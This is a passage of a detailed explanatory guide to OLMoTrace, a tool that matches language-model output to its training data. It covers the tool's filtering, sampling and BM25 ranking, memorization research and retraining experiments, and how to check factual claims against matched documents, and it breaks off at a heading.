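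OLMoTrace filters the spans it displays, which is a serious limitation for anyone using the display as a record. HKUST Library's *Look Inside an LLM with OLMoTrace* describes the tool as suited to auditing and regulatory compliance in fields such as healthcare and finance. An auditor would need the full list of maximal spans, which OLMoTrace computes before filtering. Since the core code is open, an operator can raise the quota of spans kept or save the whole list.

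### At most ten documents per span

OLMoTrace next fetches extracts from up to ten documents containing each span it has kept. Most maximal spans occur no more than ten times, because the search extends every match as far as it can and longer phrases occur in fewer places. If a span occurs more than ten times, OLMoTrace picks ten occurrences at random.

A phrase that occurs 11 times and one that occurs 11 million times look much the same in the panel, so a reader may mistake the ten documents shown for the complete set. The quickest way to avoid this is to count the phrase's occurrences with infini-gram.

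Sampling can easily miss an important document, such as the original source of a phrase. If 1,000 pages contain the phrase and 999 of them copied it from the remaining one, a random sample of ten has a 1% chance of including the original. A second trace of the same response may also return different pages, so any document a user plans to rely on is worth saving.

Duplicate documents also take up places in the results. Liu and colleagues point out that the pretraining data contains more than ten copies of many documents, so ten results could all be the same article. The panel flags at least some repeats. In Willison's trace, it showed a note that one document appeared twice in the results, with a link to see both.

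An early version of OLMoTrace dropped every span with more than ten occurrences, so it needed no sampling. Liu and colleagues abandoned this rule, which would have hidden a passage just because the corpus contained many copies of it.

### Merging overlapping spans

To reduce clutter, OLMoTrace then joins overlapping spans into one highlight. It also combines extracts from the same document into one entry in the panel.

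The two maximal spans in the toy response "the cat sat on the rug" overlap, so OLMoTrace would merge them and highlight the whole sentence, although no document contains it. (A six-token response has a quota of only one span, so imagine the sentence as part of a longer answer in which both survive the filter.)

The same thing can happen with a false claim about a person. Suppose a model writes "Ada Reyes was born in Lima in 1968 and studied medicine in Paris". One training document, about Reyes, contains "Ada Reyes was born in Lima in 1968 and", and another, about somebody else, contains "in 1968 and studied medicine in Paris". Because the two matches overlap by three words, the whole sentence is highlighted without a break, and a hurried reader sees it as the best-supported sentence in the answer, even though Reyes never went to Paris.

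Merging can't join separate sentences, because no span continues past a full stop. Within a sentence, readers can check whether a single document contains the whole highlight. Each document's extract shows the matching words in bold, and a "Locate Span" button narrows the highlights to those the document contains. If no document contains the whole highlight, the model may have put the sentence together from separate pieces.

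### Ranking with BM25

With 23 spans and up to ten documents each, the panel could hold 230 entries. OLMoTrace sorts them with BM25, a formula that search engines have used since the 1990s. BM25 gives a document points for each word it shares with a query, and more points for words that few other documents contain. One common version gives document *d* this score for query *q*:

$$\text{score}(d,q) = \sum_{w \in q} \text{idf}(w)\, \frac{f(w,d)\,(k+1)}{f(w,d) + k\left(1 - b + b\,\dfrac{|d|}{\text{avg}}\right)}$$

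$$\text{idf}(w) = \ln\left(1 + \frac{M - m(w) + 0.5}{m(w) + 0.5}\right)$$

The idf part is the weight of a word *w*, where *M* is the number of documents in the collection and *m*(*w*) is the number that contain *w*. In the fraction, *f*(*w*, *d*) is how often *w* occurs in document *d*, |*d*| is the document's length, and avg is the average document length. The constants *k* and *b*, often 1.5 and 0.75, control how much repetition and length matter.

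Suppose a trace about Celine Dion fetches 100 documents, of which 4 contain "Dion" and 60 contain "career". The weights are 3.11 for "Dion" and 0.51 for "career", so a match on "Dion" adds about six times as much to a document's score. Each repeat of a word adds less than the one before, which stops a page from reaching the top simply by repeating a name. In a document of average length, five mentions of "Dion" score only 1.92 times as much as one.

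OLMoTrace ranks the documents it has fetched using the user's prompt and the whole response together as the query. A word's weight depends on how common it is in those documents, not in the whole training corpus. If nearly all of them mention Dion, her name has little effect on the ranking, and the order depends mostly on less central words.

Longer responses produce higher scores because they contain more words to share. Liu found that the highest possible score was about 0.18 times the number of characters in the response, so OLMoTrace divides each score by that amount. It then sorts the documents into three levels:

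| Relevance | Score after division | Raw score for a 2,000-character response |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.7 or more | 252 or more |
| Medium | 0.5 to 0.7 | 180 to 252 |
| Low | Below 0.5 | Below 180 |

Each document gets a coloured bar, with the strongest colour for high relevance. A highlighted span in the response takes the colour of its most relevant document, so one highly relevant document among ten gives it the strongest colour. In Liu's test, 14% of documents and 19% of spans reached the high relevance level.

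The highlight colour reflects how many words the text around a match shares with the conversation, so it doesn't indicate how long or unusual the match is. A whole sentence copied from an off-topic page can have a paler highlight than a common phrase from a page on the same subject as the conversation. A reader who wants to know where some wording came from should look at the pale highlights too.

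BM25 also ignores word order and meaning. "Vaccines cause autism" and "vaccines do not cause autism" share three words, so a page that refutes a claim can score as well as one that makes it. A paraphrase in different words scores badly. The extract on screen can also mislead, because the score covers 500 tokens around the match and the panel at first shows only 80. The words that raised a document's score may be hidden until the reader opens it.

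BM25's word counts are less reliable for short answers, which contain few words to match. *DebugLM* (2026) used BM25 to identify which of several training datasets a model's answer came from, and BM25 was never right on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge with short answers. OLMoTrace's task is easier because it ranks documents that already contain a matching phrase, and it also uses the prompt. Even so, its ranking deserves less trust for a one-line reply than for an essay.

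Small edits to copied text can also make its source harder to find. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code in which variables and functions had been renamed. It measured performance by mean reciprocal rank, which gives full marks when the true source ranks first, half marks when it ranks second, and so on. OLMoTrace did better than another method, HST, on snippets of 7 tokens, but scored 29.7 to 45.3 points lower out of 100 on snippets longer than 15 tokens. Each new name breaks a long match into short ones that many programs share, so the true source no longer ranks first. When a short match occurs more than ten times, the random sample may leave out the source, so it is never ranked.

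### How relevant the top documents are

Liu and colleagues checked whether the documents at the top of the panel were on the right subject. They took the 98 conversations, all from Ai2's internal use of the Playground, and asked one human expert to score the first five documents in each from 0 to 3. Their guidelines give examples for someone asking about the symptoms of breast cancer:

| Score | Meaning | Example |
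|---|---|---|
| 0 | A different topic | Symptoms of a heart attack, or of brain cancer |
| 1 | A broader topic, or too little information | Cancer in general |
| 2 | The right topic in a slightly different context, or too specific | A side effect of breast cancer treatment |
| 3 | A direct match in topic and scope | A symptom specific to breast cancer |

The expert gave the first document an average score of 1.90 and the top five an average of 1.43. Liu and colleagues then gave the same task to OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose averages were slightly lower, at 1.73 and 1.28. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the expert's, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The researchers then used GPT-4o alone to score the documents as they changed one setting at a time. The table shows its scores after each change and counts a document as relevant if it scored 2 or 3.

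| Change, in order | First document: average | First document: relevant | Top five: average | Top five: relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | 1.73 | 62.2% | 1.28 | 47.0% |
| Stop dropping spans with more than 10 occurrences | 1.56 | 57.1% | 1.37 | 49.4% |
| Rank spans by unigram probability instead of length | 1.74 | 64.3% | 1.44 | 52.9% |
| Apply BM25 to 500 tokens of context instead of 100 | 1.78 | 62.2% | 1.49 | 54.5% |
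| Add the prompt to the BM25 query (final version) | 1.82 | 63.3% | 1.50 | 55.1% |

Choosing spans by rarity instead of length improved the first document the most. It raised the average relevance score from 1.56 to 1.74 and the share of relevant first documents from 57.1% to 64.3% (56 to 63 conversations). This is reasonable evidence for the choice, though seven conversations is not many. The last two changes moved the share by only one or two conversations, which could easily be chance.

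Over the whole process, the number of conversations with a relevant first document rose only from 61 to 62. Much of the gain from ranking by rarity just made up for the loss from the first change. The top five documents improved more clearly, with the share that were relevant rising from 47.0% to 55.1%. Even in the final version, more than a third of first documents and nearly half of the top five were not relevant by this standard, so a disappointing panel like Willison's was not unusual.

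The final scores may be somewhat too high. Liu and colleagues chose the judge model and instructions whose scores best matched the human ones, and they appear to have tuned the settings on the same 98 conversations used for the reported results. No human scored the final version, but GPT-4o was stricter than the expert on the early version, so a person might have rated the final one a little higher. Because only one expert gave scores, we also can't tell how closely two people would have agreed.

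The study measures topical relevance, not whether a document supports the model's answer or influenced it. A web page that lists an invented symptom of breast cancer would score 3, and so would a page that contradicts the model's answer. A page on an unrelated subject would score 0 even if the model had learned the matching phrase from it. Ai2 did not claim influence when it launched the tool. "Scientifically, we won't say this is the cause," Hanna Hajishirzi, who directs Ai2's language research, told GeekWire, although she found the connection intuitive. The scores also cover only documents that OLMoTrace displayed, so they don't show how many better ones the filter or the random sample left out.

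### Personal data, copyright and toxic text

A trace displays more text than the model wrote. A ten-token match comes with an 80-token extract, which the reader can expand to 500 tokens, and usually with the address of the original web page. A harmless phrase in a response can therefore lead to a page that also contains a phone number, song lyrics or a string of racial insults. Although the training data is public, hardly anyone would otherwise come across that page among 3.2 billion documents.

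Liu and colleagues tried in an internal exercise to make OLMoTrace display material of this kind. They got it to show news articles and song lyrics but found no copyrighted books or personal data. The lack of personal data is only mildly reassuring, because a small team can check very few of the possible results. OLMoTrace also chooses documents at random, so a prompt that was safe once may bring up something else the next time.

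A rights holder who finds an infringing document can use a form to ask Ai2 to remove it. Ai2 can then take the document out of the search without rebuilding the index, which would take days. But this depends on the rights holder noticing the document, and it may have been on display for months by then.

Ai2 filters personal data with regular expressions, which are patterns of characters, and blocks any document containing text that matches one. Regular expressions work well for information with a fixed format, such as email addresses and phone numbers. They are much worse at catching a sentence that names a private person and describes an illness.

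A language model can catch some of what patterns miss. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* describes a small model that detects contact details, passwords and similar information on the operator's own machine, so the text doesn't have to leave it. OpenAI warns that the model makes mistakes and can overlook uncommon identifiers, so it would be used alongside the patterns, and some personal data could still get through. It would also be slow, because checking 500 tokens from each of 230 documents would mean reading 115,000 tokens per trace on a server without graphics processors. It would be more practical to check the short extracts first and the longer passage only when somebody opens it.

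Toxic text has the weakest protection. The Playground screens what users type, but Liu and colleagues added no filter for the documents. Screening prompts stops some people from searching for abusive text, but it doesn't protect a user who asks an innocent question and gets a match on an abusive page. An operator could run a toxicity classifier on each extract and hide the ones it flags behind a warning, or show only the document's address and the matching words.

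When the operator blocks a matching document, the panel should show that a match exists and that the operator has withheld it. Otherwise a reader could think there was no match. Blocking doesn't affect copies of the corpus or the index that people have already downloaded, and the model may still reproduce text from a blocked document.

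## Deciding whether wording came from the matched document

When OLMoTrace displays a document, the reader still has to decide whether the model's wording came from it. The model may have composed the wording itself, or learned it from other training documents that contain the same words. Most matches in ordinary answers are too short to rule out the first possibility, and the long ones usually occur in several documents.

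### Checking a single match

Six checks help to tell these cases apart. They take a few minutes with OLMoTrace and infini-gram's public search service.

1. Look for the words in the prompt. A model that echoes its user, or quotes a page it has just fetched, is copying from there. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, asked OLMo 2 32B Instruct to repeat 3,000 passages from training data and 3,000 from elsewhere, and it succeeded equally often with both.
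2. Measure the whole overlap between the response and the document, across full stops. Researchers who study memorization usually want at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, before they count a match as evidence, according to Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*.
3. Ask how unusual the wording is as a phrase. A private person's full name next to an exact date is distinctive, while "societal implications of technology" is a stock phrase.
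4. Count the occurrences with infini-gram, since OLMoTrace shows ten documents per span at most.
5. Open several of the documents and see whether they are copies of one text. If so, that text is the likely origin of the wording, though the match can't show which copy the model learned it from. If the documents are unrelated, the phrase is probably in general use.
6. Compare the text around the match. A response that goes on to make the document's next two points, in the same order and with the same minor details, has far more in common with it than one phrase.

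| Result of the checks | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|
| Short, ordinary wording in many unrelated documents | The phrase is in general use, and no single document is its source |
| Short but odd wording in one document | A possible source, worth reading in full |
| 50 tokens or more, in many copies of one text | The model very probably learned the text, from an unknown copy or from several |
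| 50 tokens or more in one document, and the surrounding text also matches | The document is the best candidate, unless a near-copy turns up |

Anyone with their own index can automate part of this. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) released SimpleTrace, an open-source tool that applies OLMoTrace's procedure to large batches of outputs. They rebuilt the procedure from the OLMoTrace paper because they found that only OLMoTrace's infini-gram interface was public. SimpleTrace can let a span run past a full stop, and it joins overlapping spans only if the joined text also occurs in the corpus, so a highlight never combines pieces from different documents.

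### The Tolkien-style story

Liu and colleagues use a story that OLMo wrote in the style of J. R. R. Tolkien to show how OLMoTrace can trace an expression that looks creative. OLMoTrace matched the story's line "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. They call the fan fiction a potential source, and the evidence supports no stronger claim.

The line has five everyday words, or about seven tokens. It is also famous, because Bilbo Baggins shouts it in the 2012 film of *The Hobbit*. Reviews, fan pages, other fan fiction and many holiday blogs repeat it, so it must occur far more than ten times in 4.6 trillion tokens. These pages are separate documents that share one line, not copies of one text, and the fan fiction writer was probably quoting the film too.

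OLMoTrace ranks matched documents with BM25, which gives higher scores to documents that share more words with the conversation. In a conversation about Tolkien, a hobbit story will therefore rank above a holiday blog containing the same line, whichever of them the model learned it from. So the fact that the matched document is about hobbits doesn't show that the line came from it.

Liu and colleagues report only the shared phrase. A shared plot or several shared sentences would be much stronger evidence that the wording came from the fan fiction. If Ai2 deleted that one story and trained OLMo again, the new model would almost certainly still be able to produce the phrase.

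### Why a low span probability does not rule out coincidence

OLMoTrace chooses which spans to display by their span unigram probability, and the values are so small that they seem to exclude coincidence. Take a span of ten tokens, each of which makes up 1 in 1,000 tokens of the corpus. Its span unigram probability is 10<sup>-30</sup>. Multiplying that by the 4.6 trillion positions where the span could begin gives the number of times it should occur by chance:

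$$4.6 \times 10^{12} \times \left(\tfrac{1}{1{,}000}\right)^{10} \approx 5 \times 10^{-18}$$

At that rate, one would have to search about 200 quadrillion corpora of this size to find the span once. Yet stock phrases of ten tokens or more, such as Wikipedia's notice "Please help improve this article by adding citations to reliable sources", occur thousands of times in a single corpus.

The calculation goes wrong because it treats the tokens as independent. After "adding citations to reliable", the next word is almost certain to be "sources", however rare that word is in the corpus as a whole. The correct formula multiplies the probability of each token *given the tokens before it*:

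$$P(t_1, \dots, t_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

In a stock phrase, most of the later factors are close to 1.

Multiplying token frequencies gives a large error even for three tokens. If "University" and "Washington" each make up 1 in 10,000 tokens and "of" makes up 1 in 50, the 1.4 trillion tokens of RedPajama should contain "University of Washington" about 280 times. The real count is 2,349,754, more than 8,000 times as high.

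OLMoTrace also selects spans with low values, so every trace of a long answer shows some very low ones, even if the model copied none of the answer.

To judge properly whether a match is a coincidence, one needs to know how often a model's output exactly matches text it never trained on. Cooper and colleagues measured this for the base version of OLMo 2 32B, before post-training. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated before the model's training data ended in December 2023, and 5,000 from entries dated 2024. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage, had it pick the most probable token at every step, and checked whether its continuation matched the passage exactly.

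The model matched the next 10 tokens in 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.84% of the new ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent recall could be ordinary prediction. It matched the next 50 tokens in 0.74% of the training passages and in only one new passage, which turned out to contain text from the training data. This is good evidence for the 50-token rule.

Cooper and colleagues also turn the comparison into a test for single passages. They score a passage by the probability that the model gives it, then score *N* comparable passages that the model can't have seen, and calculate

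$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of unseen passages that score at least as high}}{N + 1}$$

If none of 99 unseen passages scores as high, the result is 0.01. Unlike span unigram probability, this measures how easily predictable text could pass for memorized text. But it depends on choosing the unseen passages well. When Cooper and colleagues used a 2025 novel, *Sunrise on the Reaping*, as the unseen text for *The Hunger Games*, they had to remove its quotations from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had already learned.

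Chance matches are more common in a trace than in this test, because any part of an answer can match any part of the corpus. Barmina and colleagues traced their prompt sentences, none of which occurs whole in the training data. These sentences still shared spans of 6.5 to 8 tokens with it on average, and the longest was 49 tokens. The spans that OLMoTrace displayed in Liu's test averaged 10.4 tokens, which is not much longer than the average for these unseen sentences.

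Short matches can also add up to a large total. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) measures how much of a copyrighted book a model can reproduce after extra training, by counting every run of five or more words that its outputs share with the book. In the paper's control comparisons, two unrelated books overlap by 0.9% on average, but a book overlaps by 11.1% with a model's outputs about a different book. The volume of output probably explains much of the difference. As Cooper points out, the model writes about 100 times as much text as the book contains, and a match in any one output counts.

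The paper's main results, averages of 35% and 49%, are well above that floor. Cooper still considers them invalid, partly because each prompt was a detailed summary of the passage the model was supposed to recall, and might contain phrases from it. The control can't detect this, since its summaries came from the other book.

### Deleting the matches and training again

The most direct way to find out whether a model needs certain documents is to delete them and train it again. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, did this with small models. (Ken Liu, the lead author, is not the Jiacheng Liu who developed OLMoTrace.)

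Researchers trained models of four sizes, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters, on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They then took the first 50 tokens of every training document, gave each model the first 25, and recorded when it produced the other 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion parameters did so for 151,598 sequences. They deleted these sequences from the training data, trained a new model from scratch and repeated the test.

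Their mildest filter deleted only exact copies of the 50 tokens. Stricter filters deleted any 50-token stretch of training text that shared a shorter run of tokens with one of the sequences. For the 1.6-billion-parameter model, the results were:

| Text deleted | Share of training tokens deleted | Sequences still completed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies of all 50 tokens | 0.05% | 40.1% |
| Stretches sharing 20 tokens in a row | 0.6% | 8.0% |
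| Stretches sharing 10 tokens in a row | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| Stretches sharing 5 tokens in a row | 31% | 1.1% |

The new model could thus still reproduce about 60,700 of the sequences word for word, although its training data no longer contained exact copies of them. The other sizes gave similar results, from 40.1% to 47.9% after exact deletion.

Near-duplicates explain some of these cases. One of the sequences was a sentence introducing and quoting the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution. Deleting it left pages that introduced the amendment differently, or had "where in" for "wherein", and the model could learn the text from any of them.

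Templates explain other matches, where the text shared with other documents is shorter. One website begins its pages with "A selection of articles related to", the topic, and some standard sentences about its library. The 50-token sequence from its page on the history of the atomic nucleus is unique, but the prompt already contains the topic, and the model can learn the standard sentences from the site's other pages. Even the 20-token filter missed these pages because the topic repeatedly breaks up the shared text.

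The sequences that survived the strictest filter were mostly patterns that anyone could continue, such as the ten times table, the letters of an alphabetical index, or a run of dates. One was a numbered list of American presidents with their years in office. Continuing that list takes some knowledge, but a model can learn it from pages with quite different wording. The filter also removed nearly a third of all the training text, so part of the fall to 1% may come from losing unrelated material.

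Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues looked for near-duplicates of only six surviving sequences, because each search took a lot of computation, but they found some for all six. They saw no model recreate a distinctive passage without similar text or an obvious pattern to work from. They also produced the effect on purpose by training a model on many scrambled versions of a text until it wrote the original.

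The 40% figure is a reason to be cautious about naming a source. Before the deletion, a trace would have found an exact match for every one of these sequences, yet the model could produce them without any of the matching text. The matches may still have made the wording more probable.

In the other 60% of cases, the model stopped producing the exact completion, so exact copies clearly matter too. However, the researchers deleted all the copies of a sequence together, so the result shows little about the effect of any one copy, and chance differences between training runs probably caused some of the losses. In OLMo's corpus, which is over 100 times larger, a typical passage is likely to have even more near-duplicates. Because any of these could also be the source of the wording, it is worth searching for shorter, distinctive pieces of the passage, or for two such pieces close together, before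 naming a document.

Cooper and colleagues object to one reading of this experiment. They argue that if near-duplicates of a sequence remained in the data, the sequence was never really removed, so its completion is no reason to distrust long matches as evidence of memorization. The two groups disagree less than this objection suggests, since Liu's (2025) slides about the experiment, *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?*, also include a draft describing completion as strong evidence that the text was in the training data in a broad sense. On either view, a long match can show that a model learned a text without showing which document it learned the text from.

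Comparison with a second model can sometimes replace retraining. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) counts a piece of code as memorized only if the model that trained on it reproduces it almost exactly and a reference model does not. By that standard, the model had memorized between 0.4% and 0.8% of the functions in most setups. A reader can try a rough version by giving the same prompt to a different model. If that model also produces the phrase, the phrase is probably widespread, but the matched document could still be the source because both models may have trained on it.

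### How often long matches occur

Ordinary prompts rarely produce long matches. Barmina and colleagues tested three base models against their pretraining data: Comma, trained on openly licensed English text; DFM Decoder, a version of Comma trained further on mostly Danish text; and OLMo 3 32B. For OLMo 3 they built their own index of Dolma 3, which takes up 52 terabytes. They generated 10,000 outputs of up to 256 tokens for each kind of prompt and counted those with a match of at least 50 tokens. The ranges below cover all the models and corpora.

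| Prompt | Outputs with a long match | Prompts with a long match in at least one of ten outputs |
|---|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% | 3.3–7.2% |
| An unseen sentence similar to the training data | 1.4–2.8% | 10.7–16.2% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% | 21.1–35.9% |
| None | 1.9–41.4% | |

Prompts from training documents produced long matches at least ten times as often as everyday sentences did, so an audit that uses only such prompts is a poor guide to what ordinary users will see. It also doesn't capture the worst case, because OLMo 3 reached 41.4% with no prompt, mostly by writing code and coding exercises. Comma tended to produce software licences, code and standard web pages. The everyday sentences sometimes led to Bible passages or texts from reading tests.

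The text in a long match usually has many copies in the training data. Its first 50 tokens typically occurred between 18 and 71 times in Dolma 3, depending on the type of prompt, and between 10 and 149 times in Comma's corpus. Knowing which document a prompt came from doesn't reliably identify the source of a match either. Only 1.0% to 2.2% of the outputs continued that document correctly for 50 tokens, so most of the long matches came from other documents.

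Some long matches occur only once in the corpus, and 6.6% of Comma's unprompted outputs contained one. These matches are the best candidates for naming a source, but the model may have seen a document more than once even if the corpus contains it only once. Comma trained on 2 trillion tokens drawn from a corpus of 464 billion, so it saw the average document about four times. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training, adds that when a model seems to have memorized something from a single exposure, it has often reconstructed a template or a frequent pattern.

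In *Mimir*, Schneider-Kamp, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) audited their own small Danish and English model using the method of Barmina and colleagues, who are also among Mimir's developers. They found matches of 50 tokens or more in two of 141 million training documents when they used 1,000 ordinary prompts, and in 847 when they used 2,000 prompts taken from training documents. Many of the longer matches were formulas, code or sequences of numbers.

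The paper reports these results as percentages of all the documents, with a maximum of 0.015%. This makes memorization look rarer than it is, because the outputs from 3,000 prompts could only have matched a tiny part of such a large collection. Comparing the two kinds of prompt is more useful. Per prompt, the training extracts led to roughly 200 times as many matching documents, although some of these may be copies of the same text.

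In a separate audit, the Mimir team gave the model 64 tokens from a training text and checked whether it produced the next 64 exactly. It did so in 5,562 of 136.6 million tests, or about one in 25,000. Only 62 of those matches were prose. The only one that raised a copyright concern was a predictable line from a repetitive traditional song.

None of these audits covers the large chat models that people usually trace. Barmina and colleagues tested only base models because testing a chat model would also have required indexing its post-training data, and the matches would have mixed the effects of pretraining and post-training. They warn against applying their results to chat models without testing, since post-training may make a model repeat training text more or less often. They cite an earlier study in which Aerni and colleagues gave chat models ordinary prompts and found that up to 15%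 of the output overlapped with a large sample of the web. But that study counted any shared run of 50 characters, about nine words, so much of the overlap may be too short to distinguish memorization from ordinary English.

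## Checking a factual claim against matched documents

Someone who only wants to check a fact doesn't need to know where the model got its wording, because the statement can be true regardless. They have to check whether the matched document supports the claim and whether the document is right. OLMoTrace performs neither check, but it gives the reader a document to examine.

### The Space Needle example

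Liu and colleagues illustrate fact checking with OLMo's statement "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair,". Clicking the highlighted statement narrows the panel to the documents that contain it. The panel shows ten, the most that OLMoTrace fetches, so the phrase may well occur in others.

The "View Document" button shows a longer passage and, for most pretraining documents, the address of the original web page. That page shows who published it, when, and for what purpose, which an extract rarely does. If the page has changed or disappeared since the crawl, the reader has to rely on the training copy or look for the original in a web archive.

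A matched document may not be an authoritative source. When Ai2 demonstrated the tool with a question about the Space Needle, one of the documents was someone's blog, according to The AI Economy's *Meet OLMoTrace*. Ai2 told the newsletter that a document's position in the results doesn't indicate its authority.

The wording of the claim may also exclude better sources. The event is usually called the World's Fair, and the tower's name is normally capitalized. The search matches exact tokens, so a page with "The Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair" would not match the span as Liu and colleagues print it. Carefully edited pages are the most likely to use the standard forms and therefore to be missing. A reader can find them by searching infini-gram for the standard wording, or for "Space Needle" within 100 tokens of "1962".

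Some claims need a better source than others. A blogger is probably right about the year of a famous fair, but is a poor authority on who paid for the tower. The document's age also matters for facts that change, such as the price of a ticket. A page from a training corpus that ends in 2023 can't confirm today's price.

### Four checks, in order

It helps to check the documents in a fixed order, because one that fails an early check may need no further reading.

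The first thing to check is how much of the claim the span contains. The Space Needle span contains the whole claim, including the tower, the fair and the year. A shorter match, "was built for the 1962 World Fair,", would be just as true of Seattle's monorail. Pronouns cause the same problem, since "She won the prize in 1998" can match a page about a different woman. In Willison's biography, the phrase "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in" began after the name and stopped before the place, so it contained no checkable fact. A document with a partial match can still support the claim if it gives the missing part in other words, but the reader has to read the document to find out. The Space Needle match ends at a comma, so anything OLMo wrote after the comma needs its own check.

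Next, see what the document does with the words. The bold text in an extract contains only what the document and the response have in common. If the document has a "not" or an "according to legend" that the response lacks, it will always be outside the bold text. Suppose a model writes "Napoleon was unusually short", which is false. All of these invented sentences would match:

| Sentence in the document | What the document does with the claim |
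|---|---|
| Napoleon was unusually short, even for his time. | Asserts it |
| Historians reject the story that Napoleon was unusually short. | Denies it |
| British cartoonists told the public that Napoleon was unusually short. | Reports that others made it |
| In this novel, Napoleon was unusually short and afraid of horses. | Tells it as fiction |
| True or false: Napoleon was unusually short. | Asks about it |

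Only the first document supports the claim, and that document is wrong. The words that show whether a page supports the claim can also be far from the matched text, for example in a title such as "Ten myths about Napoleon", so it is worth opening the full page before relying on it.

Then find out how many independent sources there are. Ten results can all be copies of one article, and a little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose that a page of a certain kind is nine times as likely to make a claim if the claim is true as if it is false (the figure is invented). With *k* independent pages that make the claim,

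$$\text{odds after reading} = \text{odds before} \times 9^{k}$$

If one page multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 9, three independent pages multiply them by 729, but three copies of the same page still multiply them by only 9. Identical sentences around the match or a shared misspelling suggest copying. Pages with different wording may still share a source, because many websites rewrite the same Wikipedia article.

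Even for independent pages, this calculation overstates the support for the claim, because OLMoTrace selects documents that share wording with the response. Pages that give a different answer mostly don't appear. The panel would look the same if 20 pages dated the tower to 1962 and 20,000 dated it to some other year.

The last check is therefore to look for documents that contradict the claim. For the Space Needle, one could count how often its name occurs near "1962" and then near "1964", the year a world's fair opened in New York. A page about both fairs will add to both counts, so it helps to read a few of the results. The date with the larger count may still be wrong, because a popular mistake can appear on more pages than its correction. Jiacheng Liu, who led the work on OLMoTrace, told GeekWire that some training documents contain false information and had misled the model. A false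 statement learned from such pages could pass the first three checks, with the whole claim in one span and several independent pages asserting it. When documents disagree, or the answer matters, the reader needs a more authoritative source on the subject, which may not be in the corpus.

### A false sentence made from two true documents

Suppose a model writes this sentence:

> The Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair and designed by Minoru Yamasaki.

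The first half is true and the second is false. Yamasaki designed the Pacific Science Center, another building from the same fair, while the Space Needle came from the office of the architect John Graham. Now suppose that the training corpus contains these two sentences, both true, on separate pages:

- "The Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair and opened on its first day."
- "The Pacific Science Center was built for the 1962 World's Fair and designed by Minoru Yamasaki."

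If no other document has a longer match, OLMoTrace will find two maximal spans:

| Matching span | Subject of the document |
|---|---|
| The Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair and | The Space Needle |
| was built for the 1962 World's Fair and designed by Minoru Yamasaki. | The Pacific Science Center |

The spans overlap by eight words, so if both pass the filter, they become a single highlight, as in the Ada Reyes example. Both documents are about the right fair in the right city, which helps them rank well. Every word of the false sentence has a match in a true and relevant document.

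The highlight is still no evidence that Yamasaki designed the Space Needle. That claim connects a tower to an architect, and neither document makes the connection. The first doesn't mention Yamasaki, and the second is about a different building. Both pages could contain exactly the same words whoever had designed the tower. If *H* stands for these two matches and *C* for the claim about Yamasaki, then

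$$\frac{P(H \mid C)}{P(H \mid \text{not } C)} \approx 1$$

and evidence with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds of a claim where they were. The first document does support the other half of the sentence, about the fair. This is why it helps to split a sentence into separate claims before checking it.

The join between the two spans is the part to check, because the subject comes from one document and the architect from the other. Searching infini-gram for "Space Needle" near "Yamasaki" is a reasonable next step, but a hit is not enough, since histories of the fair often mention both. The reader has to find a sentence that identifies who designed the Space Needle.

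According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, such matches do not explain how a model combined information from several sources. The error in the Yamasaki sentence is in how it combines that information. A fluent model can make many errors like this, because the phrases "was built for" and "designed by" fit almost any building.

### Ai2's warning and its promotion of fact checking

Liu and colleagues warn that matched documents are neither causes of an output nor citations for it. They still put fact checking first among their three example uses of the tool, and in their release post they call the tool "useful for fact checking".

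The press mostly repeated the recommendation. VentureBeat listed fact-checking "against original sources" first among the uses for companies, and wrote that users could see exactly where and how the model had learned its information. A guide from HKUST Library repeats Ai2's example of a reader tracing a sentence about Lady Gaga's career to trusted sources.

Ai2's staff described the tool differently in the same article. Sophie Lebrecht, its chief operating officer, told The AI Economy that Ai2 was showing "what is the source of that model's response". Liu said, "We're just showing you some associations". The newsletter's test fits Liu's description better, because a question about Microsoft's 50th anniversary produced a match in a document about the Soviet Union.

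Ali Farhadi, Ai2's chief executive, suggested that links to training data could lead to scores for hallucination, "assuming that the inputs were factual". Liu's remark about false documents shows why that is a large assumption for a corpus taken mostly from the web. The Yamasaki sentence would also count as fully grounded under a score based on matches.

A GeekWire article also overlooks the warning that a match doesn't show what caused an output. Anthropic had used the sum 36 + 59 to study how its model Claude does arithmetic, and traced the answer to a complex process inside Claude. The article reports that Ai2 found the sum and its answer, 95, several times in its own training data, and concludes that the model possibly, or even probably, just repeated an answer it had seen. The matches show only that OLMo could have memorized the sum. Anthropic's finding was about Claude, a different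 model whose training data is unpublished.

Still, the warning is compatible with the fact-checking example. A matched document can support a claim once somebody has read it and found that it states the claim and comes from a reliable source. The support comes from the document's content rather than from the match, so it would be just as strong if the reader had found the document another way.

OLMoTrace can help readers check a factual claim because it can only show real documents. A model that answers from its training alone gives the reader nothing to inspect, and it may invent references if asked for them. The tool is most useful when the model's sentence is specific, such as one with a name and a date, because the matching documents are then likely to be about the same thing. It can also reveal that a confidently stated claim rests on a joke, a novel or an anonymous comment. For a plain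 fact, though, a web search is usually quicker and isn't limited to pages that share the model's wording.

### How people react to displayed sources

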